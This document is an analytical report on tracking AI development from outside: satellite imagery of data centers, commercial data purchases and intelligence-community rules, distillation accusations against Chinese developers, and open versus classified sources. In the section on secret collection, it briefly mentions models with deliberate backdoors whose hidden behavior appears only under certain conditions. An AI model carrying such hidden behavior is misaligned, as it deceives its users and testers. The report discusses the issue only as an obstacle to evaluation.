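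Epoch AI also publishes a cost for each site, which it calculates by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt ($26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction). Because it uses the same rate everywhere, its $6.4 billion figure for Horinger doesn't reflect Chinese prices, which may be much lower. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, SemiAnalysis found that the Chinese company Envision had built the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. If that ratio applied to the construction share of Horinger's cost, the site would have cost about $4.8 billion.

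### Comparing announcements with images

Companies often announce progress before they have made it. The Federation of American Scientists checked a series of announcements by Khazna, the builder of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, against satellite images of the site. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. It announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before shows that the earth had been disturbed.

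On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and images from late May and June show them still working on the concrete. The apparent steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but no obvious meaning fits a building with unfinished foundations.

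Khazna had also promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025. In the April announcement, it moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so even without images an analyst could have doubted the first date, but the images made it possible to measure the delay.

The Federation's second case was Colossus 1. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image, one supplying 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image showed a third, about as large as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025, the utility announced another 150 MW for xAI, which was consistent with this estimate. Cooling equipment was less informative. The Federation cites a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

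The clearest discrepancy at Colossus 1 was in the number of gas turbines. The study reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35, which it calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and local authorities approved 15 permanent ones in July. An image from October showed 12. Counting turbines is much easier than estimating computing capacity, because the permit covers the same objects that the image shows.

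Permits can also describe a site inaccurately. By May 2026, Colossus 2 ran entirely on about 59 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Mississippi regulators had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators with a capacity of 1.2 GW, but xAI hadn't installed any of them. An analyst who relied on the permit would have estimated the capacity fairly well but misidentified the equipment supplying it.

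Analysts have also used images of Colossus 2 to correct claims about its size. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there in August 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW. In January 2026, when Musk was claiming a capacity of 1 GW, an image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By August 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had reached 946 MW of IT power, which means more than 1 GW for the whole facility.

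Outside forecasts can also be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026. To meet that date, xAI would have had to almost triple the site's cooling within weeks of the January image.

### The case against relying on images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and its regulation, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing capacity. They thought it would be difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can't show chips, but that people can use them to independently verify construction progress and visible equipment, and to make broad estimates of a site's capacity.

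The evidence since then favors Heim and Pilz on chips. Without sales records or company disclosures, nobody could tell from the outside that Zhangbei has less than half the computing capacity of Horinger. For power, images are more useful for estimating capacity than consumption. Epoch AI's capacity estimates have been more accurate than the skeptics might have expected, but an image can't show how fast the cooling fans are turning, so it is poor evidence of how much electricity a site uses on a given day.

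Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Epoch AI tells them apart by the density of their cooling, which is why it excluded Horinger's North Zone. This method fails for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips need more power.

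Thermal images could show whether a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* includes an image from the company SatVu, at a resolution of 3.5 meters, that shows where heat escapes from a Bitcoin-mining center in Texas. But Bitcoin machines and AI chips both run around the clock, so heat alone wouldn't show which of them a site houses.

### Small sites

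The Federation mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and doubted that analysts could find even these without a tip about their location. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic and put the lower limit for satellite detection at around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. A data center of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array would look out of place on such a small building.

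A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW one fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single test, in which a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. False positives could be just as serious a problem. A program that recognizes every data center may also flag many factories, and in a search of a whole country someone would have to check them all.

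More efficient chips will also let more computing capacity fit below a fixed megawatt limit. A 10 MW building would hold nearly 12,000 H100e at Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, and about 50,000 at the ratio Epoch AI forecasts for Omaha's fifth building. Even with H100s, a 100-day training run of 10^25 operations would need 2,900 chips and draw only 3 to 4 MW. Satellite images alone would probably not reveal such a run.

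### Image quality, prices and missing permits

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel. They show when builders clear the land or put on a roof, but a 5.5-meter cooling fan is smaller than one pixel. At 30 centimeters per pixel, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. Epoch AI needs images at least that sharp to count the smaller fans on chillers, and it sometimes uses drones to identify equipment or check whether a site is operating.

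Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A recent high-resolution image typically costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. Epoch AI's directory has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and a similar set could cost more than $20,000 at the top of that range. These prices are low for a government but high for a volunteer who wants to check dozens of sites every month. Older images are easier to get and often free, so it is easier to study past construction than to monitor current activity. Clouds can also hide a site for weeks.

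Permit records cost analysts little or nothing where local governments publish them. In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application can include the number and capacity of the generators, the number of planned buildings, and blueprints. Generator capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly much lower, so an analyst who relied on it would underestimate their demand.

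Local governments in the United States vary in how they publish permits, and practice varies even more abroad. Without permits, analysts lose their best source on planned buildings, and with it most of their ability to forecast. For Horinger, the local government's notice about Building 2 filled part of the gap, but it gave only a construction milestone and no power figure. An unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but analysts can't check this with satellite images until crews clear the land.

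New designs may require new conversion formulas. Tom's Hardware reports that at Envision's Galaxy campus, also in Inner Mongolia, air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop, and the site has no conventional central chiller plant. The buildings still have to shed heat, but a model based on standard chillers could badly misjudge the site's capacity. SemiAnalysis learned about the design by visiting the site in September.

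These difficulties affect how much of the world's AI computing capacity the directory includes. When it opened in November 2025, it had 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the directory covered 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is estimated from chip sales. Most of the listed sites are still in the United States, and the directory omits most sites that opened before 2024. It also omits many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a large share of the chips it doesn't cover.

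### Who uses a site

A complete and accurate map of data centers would still not show which developer was training models in them. AI companies rent much of their capacity, and they often keep the agreements secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of Omaha and Alibaba as the "likely" user of Zhangbei, and it considers ByteDance only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips at VNET's Ulanqab site. Envision is building Galaxy, which should have 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, for two internet companies that SemiAnalysis didn't name.

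The company that owns a data center may not be the one using its computing capacity. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 for its own models. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The buildings, chips and cooling could stay the same, so a satellite image from June would not show the change. Counting the site's 276,000 H100e as xAI's after the change would overestimate what xAI could train and underestimate what Anthropic could.

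Satellite images can't show how companies that share a data center divide its chips. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division all use them. Images also can't show how much of each company's share goes to training new models and how much to serving customers.

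## Buying commercial data and using records held by companies

Some data on who uses AI chips and models, and for what, is for sale. AI companies keep much of the rest in their own records. Outsiders who use either source usually get a total that someone else calculated, without the individual records behind it.

### What agencies can buy

Government agencies can buy much of the data that investors use to follow the AI industry.

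| Product | What it measures | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | buildings and equipment at one moment | archives mostly cover places that earlier customers ordered |
| Trade records | shipments, with sender, recipient and declared goods | coverage differs by country, and sellers may fill in missing names or prices |
| Web and app traffic | visits and active users, scaled up from a panel | sellers rarely reveal who is in the panel |
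| Payment data | spending by the customers of certain banks or card companies | those customers may be unusual |
| Professional profiles | jobs, skills and moves that people list online | people leave things out or update late |
| Subscription models | an analyst's estimates of, for example, chip output | sellers keep their inputs and contacts secret |

Images are the easiest data to check, because the buyer gets the evidence itself and can ask a second analyst to interpret it. A model sold by subscription gives the buyer only an estimate. The best available test is to compare the seller's old forecasts with figures that companies later reported. If two agencies subscribe to the same model, their agreement is little evidence that its estimates are right.

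Traffic figures are estimates, and they can be far off if the seller's panel of internet users isn't representative. Suppose a seller tracks one internet user in 1,000, finds 500 of them using a Chinese chatbot, and reports 500,000 users. The margin of error from chance alone is about 9%. But if the chatbot's users are half as likely as other people to join the panel, the true number is a million. A buyer can't correct for this without knowing how the seller recruits its panel.

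Epoch AI's free dataset on 5,000 American ChatGPT users could have a similar bias, though its origin is public. The users belong to the survey company YouGov's panel, and people who join survey panels may use chatbots differently from other people.

Payment data understate the use of open-weight models, since a company that runs one on its own servers pays the developer nothing. Professional profiles are less complete for China than for the United States, partly because LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023.

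### The rules for American agencies

ODNI set common rules for buying such data in May 2024. A policy memorandum, ICPM 504 (01), has since replaced them with almost the same text, and *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* dates the latest amendment to February 6, 2025. The memorandum still seems to be in force, since U.S. Space Force (2026) guidance applies the amended version and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* still lists it. That list carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

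The memorandum has stricter rules for "sensitive" commercial information. Data are sensitive if an agency gets them through a commercial transaction and expects them to include a substantial amount of information that identifies US persons. If that information is especially private, such as medical or financial details or a record of someone's daily movements, anything more than a trivial amount makes the data sensitive. US persons include permanent residents as well as citizens. ODNI exempts published works, public filings and similar databases, even if the agency pays for a subscription.

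The stricter rules therefore don't apply to most data on AI. An image of a data center doesn't identify anyone, and a newsletter about chip factories is a published work. But a bulk file of AI engineers' careers probably counts as sensitive, because it would include many Americans. The browsing records of an American traffic panel would also count, but monthly totals calculated from them would not.

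Before buying sensitive data, an agency must establish that it has a legitimate need and the legal authority, and consider whether filtered or anonymized data would be enough. It must also judge whether the data's value probably outweighs the risks to privacy, security and accuracy. The agency's head, or a senior official acting for the head, must then approve the purchase. In an emergency, the agency can buy first and complete these steps afterward. It may also rely on another agency's assessment of the same data, which saves work but can repeat that agency's mistakes.

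The rules on quality apply to all commercial data. Agencies have to look for biases in the data, but they only have to make reasonable efforts to trace its origin. They can therefore buy data from a seller that keeps its methods secret.

For sensitive data, agencies must also consider whether the seller can see what they search for. If an agency repeatedly looked up one obscure person or company, the seller's staff could guess that it was investigating. Copying the whole dataset onto government computers would avoid this, but would give the agency far more information about people it has no interest in.

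Agencies must report their purchases of sensitive data to ODNI every year, and ODNI must publish a report every two years. As of September 2026, *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* had not verified that the agencies or ODNI had delivered these reports.

ODNI's open-source strategy covers 2024 to 2026 and is about to expire. One of its aims is to coordinate purchases, which should stop agencies from paying twice for the same data. Federal News Network reported that ODNI also set a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information. Consistent citations can help readers notice when two apparently separate reports rely on the same seller.

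### The privacy objection

Critics object that agencies can buy information they would otherwise need a judge's permission to collect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. App makers and data brokers sell similar records. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, welcomed ODNI's framework but acknowledged that collecting some commercial data "would otherwise require a warrant".

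ODNI replies that the data have critical intelligence value, that existing law already protects Americans, and that companies and foreign adversaries can buy the same datasets. The last point is weak, because a foreign company can't arrest anyone. The safeguards are also internal, since an agency's own leaders approve its purchases and a future director of national intelligence could rewrite the rules without asking Congress.

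The objection is much stronger for phone locations than for most data on AI. An analyst counting the American companies that use a Chinese model does not need to see what each employee typed. Agencies could limit the conflict by asking sellers for totals, although totals are harder to check than the underlying records.

### Usage as evidence of spread

Usage data show how widely people have adopted a model, but they are poor evidence of how capable it is, because people also choose models for their price, convenience and availability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also came second to Anthropic's Fable 5 in a ranking of models for web development, but nobody could use Fable 5 at the time because Anthropic had shut off all access after the Commerce Department put it under export controls.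 A rise in GLM-5.2's use that month could have come from its price or from Fable 5's absence, even if the model was no better than people had thought.

Download counts are a rough measure of how widely a model has spread. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches a model 1,000 times can add 1,000 downloads, while a company that downloads the model once and serves it to a million customers adds one.

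Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to many models, publish each model's share of the tokens they handle. Their customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, while large companies often buy directly from an AI developer. Token shares also overstate the use of wordy models. If two models answer the same number of questions, one with 3,000 tokens per answer and the other with 1,000, the first accounts for 75% of their combined tokens.

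In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs found that both startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These examples are good evidence that use has spread beyond hobbyists, but they can't show what share of American companies use the models or how much those companies depend on them. The chairs also want to bar the models from federal contract work, which gives them a reason to choose striking examples.

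### What a developer's own records show

A developer that offers its model online can record which account sent each request, where it came from and what the model answered. Outsiders can't see these records unless the developer shares them. American developers have used theirs to accuse Chinese competitors of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

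The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they helped. DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on about 1.5 million examples, so even 150,000 good answers would be a tenth of a collection that size.

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence", based mainly on internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to senior employees' public profiles, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published a summary rather than the records. Readers can look up the profiles and product plans but can't compare them with the records.

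Even the full records might not show what a Chinese developer did with the answers. It could have trained a model on them, compared Claude with its own model or passed them on to customers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic's records could show this forwarding directly, but its conclusion that Moonshot then trained Kimi on the answers is an inference.

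If the accusation is true, traffic data would count those conversations as use of Kimi, and anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have graded Claude's answers. CAISI avoids the testing problem by running downloaded weights on its own servers. Most of the 5,380 accounts were linked to Singapore and Japan, so figures for Claude's use by country could also have been wrong.

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) describes how the company used the accusation to argue for the controls. Anthropic contends that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because the progress depends partly on American models and large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This may be right, but it makes the controls hard to judge by results, since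 supporters can attribute slow Chinese progress to the controls and fast progress to distillation.

OpenAI provided some corroboration in February, when it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Accounts from two companies with separate records are better evidence than an account from one, although both companies benefit if people believe the accusation.

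### The advisory of September 2026

US officials had addressed the issue before their most detailed statement. In April, the State Department told its diplomats to raise it with other governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 5 directed agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

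Through such cooperation, the government can get company records without buying them. ODNI counts data that companies volunteer as commercial information, but its stricter rules apply only to transactions that involve a fee or normally would. Request records that a developer hands over for free would therefore seem to fall outside those rules, even if they contain a lot of information about Americans. The general privacy principles would still apply, unless the company shared the records under one of the laws that ODNI exempts.

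On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

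That claim is much stronger than the claim that distillation took place. Five billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A small amount of very good data can have a large effect later in training, so the agencies could still be right, but the volume of requests can't establish that they are. Just Security also concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is a more modest claim and easier to support. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and only the Chinese developers could do that with their own data.

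The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and being aware of the activity is less than directing it, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it got through distillation. DeepSeek had already excluded research on data from that figure, and adding the price of the answers it got through distillation would barely change it. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $75,000, or about 1% of $5.6 million. Distillation would have saved DeepSeek the much larger cost of producing equally good data itself.

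### The replies

The Chinese government rejected the advisory. Its Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that American companies also distill Chinese models, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry didn't name the companies. The comparison is also incomplete, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids distillation and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. AP's *China Stealing American AI?* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance."

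None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek had given a partial answer in 2025, in material published with its paper on the R1 model in *Nature*. It wrote that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't included such text intentionally. That answer doesn't address the accusations about Claude.

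In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because Fable 5 had already been available for a time in June, before Anthropic shut off access. Moonshot could also have trained most of K3 earlier and used Fable's answers only in the last stage. Still, the dates limit how much Fable could have contributed and make it unlikely that K3's basic abilities came from that model.

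Other critics mostly disputed that distillation is wrong. Experts Shen quoted pointed to the lack of evidence, but also argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Caixin Global reported that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter on July 24 asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized data collection. The letter's argument is about policy and doesn't settle whether Anthropic's account of its records is accurate.

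### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check the accusations against release dates. CyberScoop's summary of the advisory lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for "R1 and R3". Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about six months after R1, so it can't have helped train the original version. It could have contributed to a later model, and "R3" may be a mistake for V3. The date shows that the list combines several models and periods, but it doesn't refute the accusation.

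They can also test whether distilled models are as good as they look. Kratsios wrote in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the match is only apparent, Chinese models should do worse on unpublished tests than on public ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed this pattern in CAISI's tests, but so did GPT-5.4 mini, an American model.

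Asking a model who made it is even less informative, because a Chinese model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's answers or from web pages that quote them.

The three agencies' agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI would strongly support the accusations if the agencies had their own evidence, such as intercepted messages. If they worked mainly from the companies' records, the advisory repeats the same evidence with more authority. Readers of the public version can't easily tell which evidence the agencies used. In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute still called the accusations "contested allegations", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

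A lawsuit could force both sides to produce records and let each challenge the other's. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying instead, because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Anthropic could also let an independent auditor examine a sample of its records under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could confirm the number of exchanges and judge whether the accounts belonged to the accused companies, but would need the Chinese developers' training data to find out whether those developers trained models on the answers.

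## How open and commercial sources compare with classified ones

Readers of the September 2026 advisory on distillation can't tell how much of it came from American companies' records and how much from secret collection. Any comparison of open and classified sources has this problem, because outsiders can examine open sources in detail but know classified ones only through official statements, leaks and files that governments release decades later.

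| | Open and commercial sources | Classified sources | Basis for the classified entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | released models, papers, trade records, large buildings | could include unreleased models, private messages and hidden sites | inference |
| Speed | testing can start within hours of a release | could give warning before a release, but recruiting an agent can take years | inference |
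| Cost | free, or up to several thousand dollars for a satellite image | about $90 billion a year for all US intelligence | documented |
| Intentions | published plans, job postings, occasional leaks | could include what leaders tell each other in private | inference |
| Sharing | free material can go to anyone | only people with clearance, unless the government declassifies it | documented |
| Checking | outsiders can repeat much of the work | only people with access can check it | documented |

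The $90 billion reported by Fortune (2023) covers work on every country and subject, so it doesn't show how much secret collection on AI costs. Fortune was reporting on a review of the intelligence agencies' response to COVID-19, in which Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee found "little indication" that the most advanced secret collection had produced information of value to policymakers. They argued for better use of open sources.

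Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a much stronger example of the value of secret collection. Commercial satellite images showed troops gathering near the border, but Russia called the build-up an exercise, and the images couldn't show whether it would attack. US agencies warned of the invasion long before it began, and the government quickly declassified some of the intelligence to counter Russian disinformation, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's chapter *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*. Similarly, an image of a Chinese data center shows roughly how much computing the owner can do but not what the owner plans to train.

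### What secret collection could add

Secret collection would help most with models that nobody outside the developer can use. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that Chinese developers quite possibly "have things privately that are really, really good", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. He offered no evidence, and analysts using public sources can only narrow the possibilities, for example by estimating how many chips a developer has. An agent inside the company or an intercepted table of test scores could show whether such a model exists and how good it is. But if the developer released the model three months later, secret collection would have given only three months' warning.

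Internal plans are another obvious target. If an American agency had listened to DeepSeek's investor meeting in May 2026, it would have known Liang Wenfeng's plans two months before the supposed transcript appeared online, and it would know whether the transcript is genuine. The public doesn't know whether any agency did so.

Secret sources could also help find data centers missing from public maps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knew the locations of far fewer. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They suggest that informants and whistleblowers might fill some of the gap, but a small site employs few people who could talk.

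*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, because they can be used to check claims about models, development practices and chip production. For locating computing power, it favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret buildings. Open and secret methods could work together here, since an open count of chips would let an agency estimate how many are missing, and an informant might say where they went.

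Spying on AI developers may be difficult. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) that Cold War methods of human intelligence were getting much harder to use, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology.

For a model that anyone can download, secret collection adds little to an estimate of capability. CAISI's testers need the weights, good tasks and enough hardware, and spying on a Chinese developer wouldn't improve any of these. Secret information could still help establish facts that testers can't learn from the weights, such as which chips the developer used for training or whether it has kept a better version. It could also reveal a deliberate backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions, which testers have no reliable way to find.

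Testing a publicly available model can still require secret information. To judge whether a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons, a tester needs to know the right answers, many of which are classified. A government laboratory can therefore grade responses that a university can't, even if both download the same model.

### The surprise at DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors asked whether good models still needed so many expensive chips. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

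Very little about DeepSeek had been secret. The article cites 2023 Chinese press profiles that described the company's pursuit of AGI and its large new office in Beijing's technology district. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, was also offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year toward computing costs. These are weak signs, since many start-ups have ambitious founders, large offices and access to subsidies.

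DeepSeek's own releases were much stronger evidence. The company put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024 and published its V3 report in December. SemiAnalysis had already written about DeepSeek several times, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that outsiders had recognized its growing ability well before R1.

American officials had also heard a good forecast of the timing. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek caught up about five months after that briefing, though OpenAI had expected an American company to catch up first.

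What the intelligence agencies knew about DeepSeek remains classified. Some Pentagon employees were reportedly curious enough to use its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. The Cipher Brief infers from policymakers' surprise that the agencies had not warned them of what DeepSeek had achieved. The inference is plausible, but *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that a warning doesn't always prevent surprise. Officials may consider the event unlikely, be busy with something more urgent, or ignore experts whose message doesn't suit them.

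Once DeepSeek's R1 came out, anyone with enough hardware could run it, which was the fastest way to assess it. Nine days after its release, Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Warner received classified briefings, but either they hadn't answered his question or he couldn't repeat the answer in public.

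Technical staff were scarce. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), Fist told a House subcommittee that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek's models relied only on the company's own analysis of them. CAISI published its first evaluation of the models at the end of September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release. Fist proposed a dedicated team of people who had worked on frontier-scale models. It would predict the abilities of unreleased models from papers, code and other clues, interpret foreign chip specifications, and combine the results with information from intelligence agencies and American developers.

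In July 2025, Ellis acknowledged that the US intelligence community had not monitored technological and economic targets well enough, according to The Washington Times (2025). This is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it concerns all the agencies' past work, not DeepSeek in particular. Ellis was one of the CIA's new leaders and had promised to change its priorities, so the failings he acknowledged were mostly his predecessors'.

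The CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology by April 2026, Ellis said in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The reports can cover chips, cloud computing, infrastructure and research. He didn't say how many reports there were, and doubling the number doesn't necessarily double their usefulness. The DeepSeek case suggests that the agencies also need people who can recognize an important result in a published paper.

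### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence closely. On June 22, 2026, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier AI would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyberattack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

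The statement names no model or rival country and gives no evidence, probability or level of confidence. Most of it is familiar security advice, such as installing updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and practicing for a break-in. The advice is sensible whether or not the forecast is right. Nobody can score the forecast properly, because the agencies didn't say which attacks would become possible or by what month.

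News reports of the warning went further than the published statement. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, reported that models able to take down governments and businesses were only months away.

According to Axios, officials attributed the urgency partly to the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models, which had approached the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected. The agencies haven't published their earlier forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether they were wrong by a month or a year. If the agencies had expected Chinese developers to remain a year behind, a six-month lag would surprise them but not someone who had read the public estimates.

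AISI's public tests support the claim that China was catching up in hacking. The Japanese example is less convincing. Axios cites Fugu Ultra, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models, including American ones. It can be useful without showing that Japan can train a frontier model itself.

The warning may have relied partly on access to American models. The Decoder reports that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic employees were working with the NSA. If the agencies had seen those models break into computers, they would have had good reason to warn businesses even without secret information about China. This is an inference, since the statement doesn't describe its sources.

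### Officials' claims about DeepSeek's chips

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules barred from China. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to evade those rules through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but wouldn't describe the companies or say whether the attempt had succeeded (*DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, Reuters story reprinted by NDTV).

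The word "access" could also refer to chips that DeepSeek legally rented abroad. Three other unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek owned H100s acquired after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that a competitor's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia disagreed, saying its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Reuters couldn't verify the number of H100s.

One of the official's figures may have come from open sources. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and defense industry, the same count as in Haver's public study. The match doesn't prove that the official used her work, but an official with access to classified intelligence may still cite public data.

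In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News. US rules barred shipments of those chips to China. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

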